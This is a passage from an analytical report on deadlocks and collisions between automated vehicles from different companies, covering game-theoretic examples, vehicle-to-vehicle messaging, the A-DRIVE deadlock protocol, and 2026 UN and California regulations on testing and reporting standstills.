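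Phan-Minh and colleagues suggest communication or a convention, and note that each car can avoid a crash by taking its cautious option. But if both do, X leaves room that Y doesn't use. With a steady stream of oncoming cars, Y could stay behind the debris for a long time.

### The yellow-light collision

Their other example shows how two cars can follow the same rules and still collide. Cars X and Y approach a yellow traffic light. Car X wrongly believes the light is about to turn red, while Car Y correctly believes it will stay yellow long enough for both to get through. Each assumes the other shares its belief.

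The table gives each outcome 4 points for safety, 2 for obeying the law and 1 for making progress, so a more important property always outweighs the less important ones. The first number in each pair is X's score. The paper has 3 where this table has 5, but the order is the same.

| X's action | Y's action | Light about to turn red | Light staying yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
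| Slow | Move | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Move | Slow | 5, 6 | 7, 6 |
| Move | Move | 5, 5 | 7, 7 |

Car X uses the "about to turn red" column, where slowing gives Y a higher score whatever X does. X therefore predicts that Y will slow. If Y slows, X scores 6 by slowing and 5 by moving, so X slows.

Car Y uses the "staying yellow" column. In that column, X scores more by moving whatever Y does, so Y predicts that X will move. If X moves, Y scores 7 by moving and 6 by slowing, so Y moves. The result is the second row, which is the worst outcome for both cars.

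Each car's reasoning leads to a single equilibrium, so a rule for choosing between equilibria wouldn't help. Phan-Minh and colleagues attribute the crash to faulty perception, which explains X's mistake but not Y's. Y saw the light correctly but wrongly assumed that X had too. Y's mistake seems the more general problem, since two cars in different positions will often have slightly different information.

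RSS might prevent this crash. Car Y seems to be behind X, because the scores indicate danger when X slows while Y moves, but not when Y slows while X moves. If Y kept the 23-metre gap calculated earlier, it could stop in time despite its wrong forecast. That gap would not help two cars whose paths cross, because neither is following the other.

The paper works through these examples by hand and does not test the profiles in simulation. It also assumes that each car can reliably tell which properties an action will satisfy, which is much of what makes driving difficult. Allowing cars to break the law in a deadlock could cause a clash if two cars did so at the same moment, as in the earlier simulations where stuck vehicles both started to move.

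### Messages between vehicles

A message from X that it was stopping would have corrected Y's forecast. Standard safety messages already give a car's current position, heading and speed ten times a second. A manoeuvre message adds the car's planned movements, so other cars can receive this information before it brakes or turns.

The delay is usually manageable. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres between messages, or 5.6 metres if three in a row are lost. If messages have a range of 400 metres, two cars approaching each other at that speed have about 14 seconds to negotiate. In a city, buildings can block the signal, so the cars may have much less time.

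Announcing an intention doesn't settle a conflict, because both cars may announce that they are going, or both that they are waiting. This is one reason communication alone didn't prevent OpenCDA's deadlocks. The cars also need a rule for deciding from the messages which car goes first.

A first come, first served rule can fail when two cars arrive almost together. *A-DRIVE* (Aoki and Rajkumar, 2022) explains that errors in location or timing can make each car believe that it has lower priority. Suppose two cars stop 0.1 seconds apart, and each estimates the other's arrival as 0.2 seconds earlier than it was. Each concludes that the other came first, so both wait.

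Two cars can agree on which goes first if each sends its own arrival time and both compare only the transmitted times. They will agree even if one clock is slightly wrong, and for coordination, agreeing matters more than correctly identifying which car arrived first.

### Reservations at junctions

A central computer can also decide the order in which cars cross a junction. In Dresner and Stone's Autonomous Intersection Management, each approaching car sends a request to a computer at the junction to reserve a path through it. The computer divides the junction into small tiles and checks whether another car has already reserved any of the same tiles for the same moment. If so, it rejects the request, and the car slows down and tries again.

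For example, suppose car A has reserved a tile from 10.0 to 10.8 seconds, and car B requests it from 10.5 to 11.3. The manager rejects the request, so B slows down and requests 11.0 to 11.8 instead. The cars don't need to predict each other, because each car's reservation specifies when its path will be free.

A lost message needn't cause a crash if no car may enter without a confirmation. The car waits, and the space goes unused. A car that arrives late or misses its planned speed is a harder problem, because it may be on a tile reserved for another car. The manager can leave extra time around each reservation, but that lets fewer cars through. Aoki and Rajkumar cite later work by Khayatian and colleagues that makes reservations more robust to disturbances and to errors in the model of how a car moves.

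Human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians can't make such reservations. The manager would need traffic lights or sensors to protect them, which removes some of the advantage. Every automated car at the junction would also depend on the manager, so they could all stop at once if it failed, much as Waymo's cars did when requests to the company's remote staff piled up.

Messages between cars remove the need for the central computer, but their usefulness depends heavily on how many cars can exchange them. Even if half of all cars can do so and they mix evenly with the rest, only a quarter of two-car encounters are between two such cars. If that half is split evenly between two incompatible formats, the figure drops to 12.5%. A manufacturer might therefore see little benefit in being first. In a simulation described earlier, there was no benefit when only one of the two cars could communicate.

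### Breaking a deadlock

Aoki and Rajkumar argue that deadlocks will happen even with good protocols. A car may stop too far over the line and block oncoming traffic. Two cars may enter a long single-track lane from opposite ends before they are close enough to detect each other. Their method, A-DRIVE, therefore aims to resolve deadlocks after they form.

Each car works out from its map, its sensors and any messages that it is part of a group waiting for one another. Three rules then decide which car gets priority:

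1. A car that believes it is inside the shared stretch of road goes before one that believes it is outside.
2. If both are inside, the car that would find it harder to back out goes first.
3. If both are outside, they draw random numbers.

The first rule helps when a car has crept over the stop line but still registers its position as behind it. Because of this error, that car is the one that backs up.

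For the second rule, each car calculates a yielding cost, which rises with its distance to the nearest passing place and with the number of cars behind it. Cars that can communicate exchange these costs. Otherwise, each car waits for

waiting time = *a* × yielding cost + random time

and then starts to reverse. Here *a* converts the cost into seconds. The car that can reverse more easily therefore moves first, and the other sees the way clear without receiving a message.

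Suppose two cars meet on a single-track lane. Car A is 40 metres from a passing place and has a car behind it. Car B is 15 metres from one and has no car behind it. Each car's score is its distance from the passing place in metres, plus 20 if a car is following it. Each point adds 0.2 seconds, and the random time is between 0 and 2 seconds.

Car A's cost is 60, so it waits between 12 and 14 seconds. Car B's cost is 15, so it waits between 3 and 5 seconds. Car B therefore always stops waiting first. If it then reverses at 1.5 metres per second, it reaches the passing place 10 seconds later, and Car A and its follower can drive through.

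If both cars have a cost of 15, only the random time determines which reverses first. If each needs half a second to notice that the other has started to reverse, there is a 44% chance that both start before noticing. They may then both back all the way out, see an empty lane and drive in again. A random time of up to 10 seconds reduces the 44% chance to just under 10%, but the first car to move then waits 2.7 seconds longer on average.

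Computers on an Ethernet network solve a similar problem by waiting a random time before resending when their transmissions collide, and by drawing that time from a wider range after each further collision. Aoki and Rajkumar consider this inefficient for cars. A computer loses a tiny fraction of a second when a retry fails, while a car may have to reverse along the lane a second time. Deciding by chance also makes little sense when one car has three others behind it and the other has none.

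### How well A-DRIVE works

Aoki and Rajkumar tested A-DRIVE in simulation on a single-track lane between 10 and 100 metres long, with 200 to 800 vehicles an hour in each direction. They compared it with a fixed priority order, in which cars from one direction always had to back up for cars from the other. They measured delays over the last 20 minutes of each 30-minute run.

The average and worst delays were shorter with A-DRIVE, although the difference was small in light traffic. In heavy traffic, the fixed order made some cars from the lower-priority direction reverse several times, which wasted more time in longer lanes.

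This is reasonable evidence that it helps to consider which car can reverse more easily. It is weaker evidence that A-DRIVE would work on real roads, because a rule that makes a car back up even when it has nearly reached the end of the lane is easy to outperform. The paper concludes that A-DRIVE also improves traffic at junctions and merges, but it reports results only for the single-track lane.

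Fixed orders have advantages that this comparison doesn't measure. They need no waiting time, and people can learn them. Under Britain's Highway Code, for example, drivers on single-track roads should give way to vehicles coming uphill whenever they can. A fixed order works best when conflicts are rare enough that it doesn't matter much if the same side always has to give way.

A-DRIVE can also fail if a car can't reverse. Near the San Francisco delivery van, for example, one Waymo couldn't reverse because another was behind it. Aoki and Rajkumar assume the passing places have enough room, and leave the case where they don't to later work.

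If a human driver facing an A-DRIVE car waits longer than the car's waiting limit, the car backs up. This resolves the deadlock, but people could learn that such cars always back up eventually.

### A convention for all companies

The waiting-time formula also tempts manufacturers to make their cars wait longer. Suppose two cars are equally hard to reverse, but company A adds 0.4 seconds per unit of difficulty and company B adds 0.2. Company B's car will almost always back up first. If B then doubles its setting, the two are equal again, but every deadlock lasts longer.

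In the earlier chicken game, each car has a loss of 2 in a stall. If one car is aggressive and the other always yields, the aggressive car's loss falls to 0 and the cautious car's falls to 1. An occasional aggressive car is therefore useful, as long as the others reliably yield. However, the cautious car's loss is still double the 0.5 it would average under a fair convention in which each car goes first half the time.

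An aggressive company loses its advantage once enough others copy it. With the original crash penalty of 100, a car gains by going only while fewer than about 2% of the cars it meets also go. With a penalty of 10,000, the limit is about 0.02%. Companies may not notice when they pass this limit, because real cars can usually still brake in time, which hides the risk until one brakes too late.

A shared convention could remove this temptation if it specified who goes first and if outsiders could check that companies followed it. Assume-guarantee profiles would help because companies could be held to the guarantees they published. But a company could still choose the most aggressive setting the contract allowed without breaking any guarantee.

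A more ambitious idea is for companies to share a prediction model. Each car would run the model on itself and try to stay close to the predicted behaviour, so the cars would tend to choose the same order. Chiva Gil and colleagues call this a "soft social convention". They argue that it also makes the model more accurate, because the cars move towards its predictions. Such a convention could apply in situations that no written rule covers.

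Sharing one prediction model across companies risks spreading the same error to all their cars. Two Waymos hit the same towed pickup after mispredicting its movement. Cars from other companies might have predicted it correctly, but with a shared model they could all have made the same mistake.

However, shared errors can be harmless or even helpful when automated cars deal only with each other. In the yellow-light example, the cars collided because only one of them was wrong. If both had wrongly believed that the light was about to turn red, both would have slowed and avoided the crash. Similarly, two cars that make the same wrong prediction about who goes first will still pass safely if both act on it.

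Companies should probably share only what their vehicles need to coordinate. They could agree on who goes first, what a manoeuvre message means and how to break a tie, while each kept its own sensors and forecasts of pedestrians, cyclists and tow trucks. An error in one company's forecasts would then not spread to other companies' fleets. The agreed rules would still have to be right, but they would be short enough for outsiders to inspect and test.

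### The UN regulation of 2026

A regulator could require such a convention, or at least require companies to test for its absence. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must maintain audited safety management systems, show that their test environments are credible, and monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, according to UN News (2026).

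The regulation relies more on these duties and on a safety case (a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough) than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. Japan's representative described the drafts this way in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Whether a company tests several automated vehicles together will therefore depend largely on its own analysis and on the authority that reviews it. An authority could ask for evidence on equilibrium mismatch if it knew about the problem, but otherwise it might approve a safety case based on one vehicle among simulated humans.

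The EU has joined the agreement under which UN regulations apply, but the United States and China haven't. The forum also considered a separate global technical regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes as requiring virtual, track and real-world testing. The United States and China both belong to the agreement behind it, but such a regulation takes effect only in countries that write it into their own law.

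### California's rules on testing and standstills

California's DMV announced more specific rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to deploy ordinary cars commercially.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to test their vehicles under controlled conditions before testing them on public roads. These conditions must simulate, as closely as practicable, where the vehicles will operate, which in a city with several robotaxi fleets could reasonably include other automated vehicles. Companies must also provide a safety case with 14 elements. Its descriptions may cover interactions with other road users and the expected fleet size, but none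 of the elements specifically requires a test with several automated vehicles.

Road testing may not fill this gap. Suppose a test car has to settle who goes first once per mile, and 1% of these encounters are with another automated car. In 50,000 miles, the car would have 500 such encounters. If one in 1,000 ended in a deadlock, there would still be a 61% chance that the test included no deadlocks.

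California requires companies that test driverless vehicles to submit monthly reports of every "immobilization", which occurs when a driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and has to be retrieved or driven by a person on the scene or remotely. Each report includes how long the vehicle stood still and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

One question comes close to covering deadlocks. It requires the company to state whether several of its own vehicles were immobilised at the same time and blocked a lane within 50 metres of each other. The answers would identify possible deadlocks to investigate, but they would also include cars that had all lost the same data connection. The question doesn't cover other companies' vehicles, so identifying a standoff like the one between a Tesla and two Waymos in Austin would require comparing the two companies' reports.

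The definition also leaves out deadlocks that end without a human driver. If two cars wait for each other for three minutes and then one moves, neither counts as immobilised. It is less clear whether a car counts if a command from remote staff gets it moving. The definition seems to exclude this case, but the report form lists such a command as one way to remove the vehicle.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires a company applying for commercial deployment to report immobilisations from the previous 12 months. The state's separate rules for robotaxi services, including the requirement to report stops of at least two minutes, remain in force, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Federal crash reports, which California also requires, don't cover standstills.

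The largest gap is probably in tests with a safety driver. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the agency limited immobilisation reports to driverless operation after comments from interested parties. The agency also dropped reports of every driver takeover because it found that they gave little insight into safety. Takeovers now count only if the driver is responding to a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably.

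Two automated cars stuck waiting for each other may both be working as designed. If a safety driver takes over and drives one of them away, the company probably doesn't have to report the deadlock. A deadlock that happens while the cars still have safety drivers would be especially useful to record, because it would do little harm and the company could still change its software before removing the drivers.

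The rules also let local emergency officials declare an area off limits, and companies must then tell their cars to leave within two minutes. This would have helped the fire crews during the San Francisco power cut, although it could send many cars onto the same few streets at once. The California DMV can reduce the number of vehicles a company tests in an area. If every company had to halve its fleet there, encounters between automated vehicles would fall by about three-quarters.
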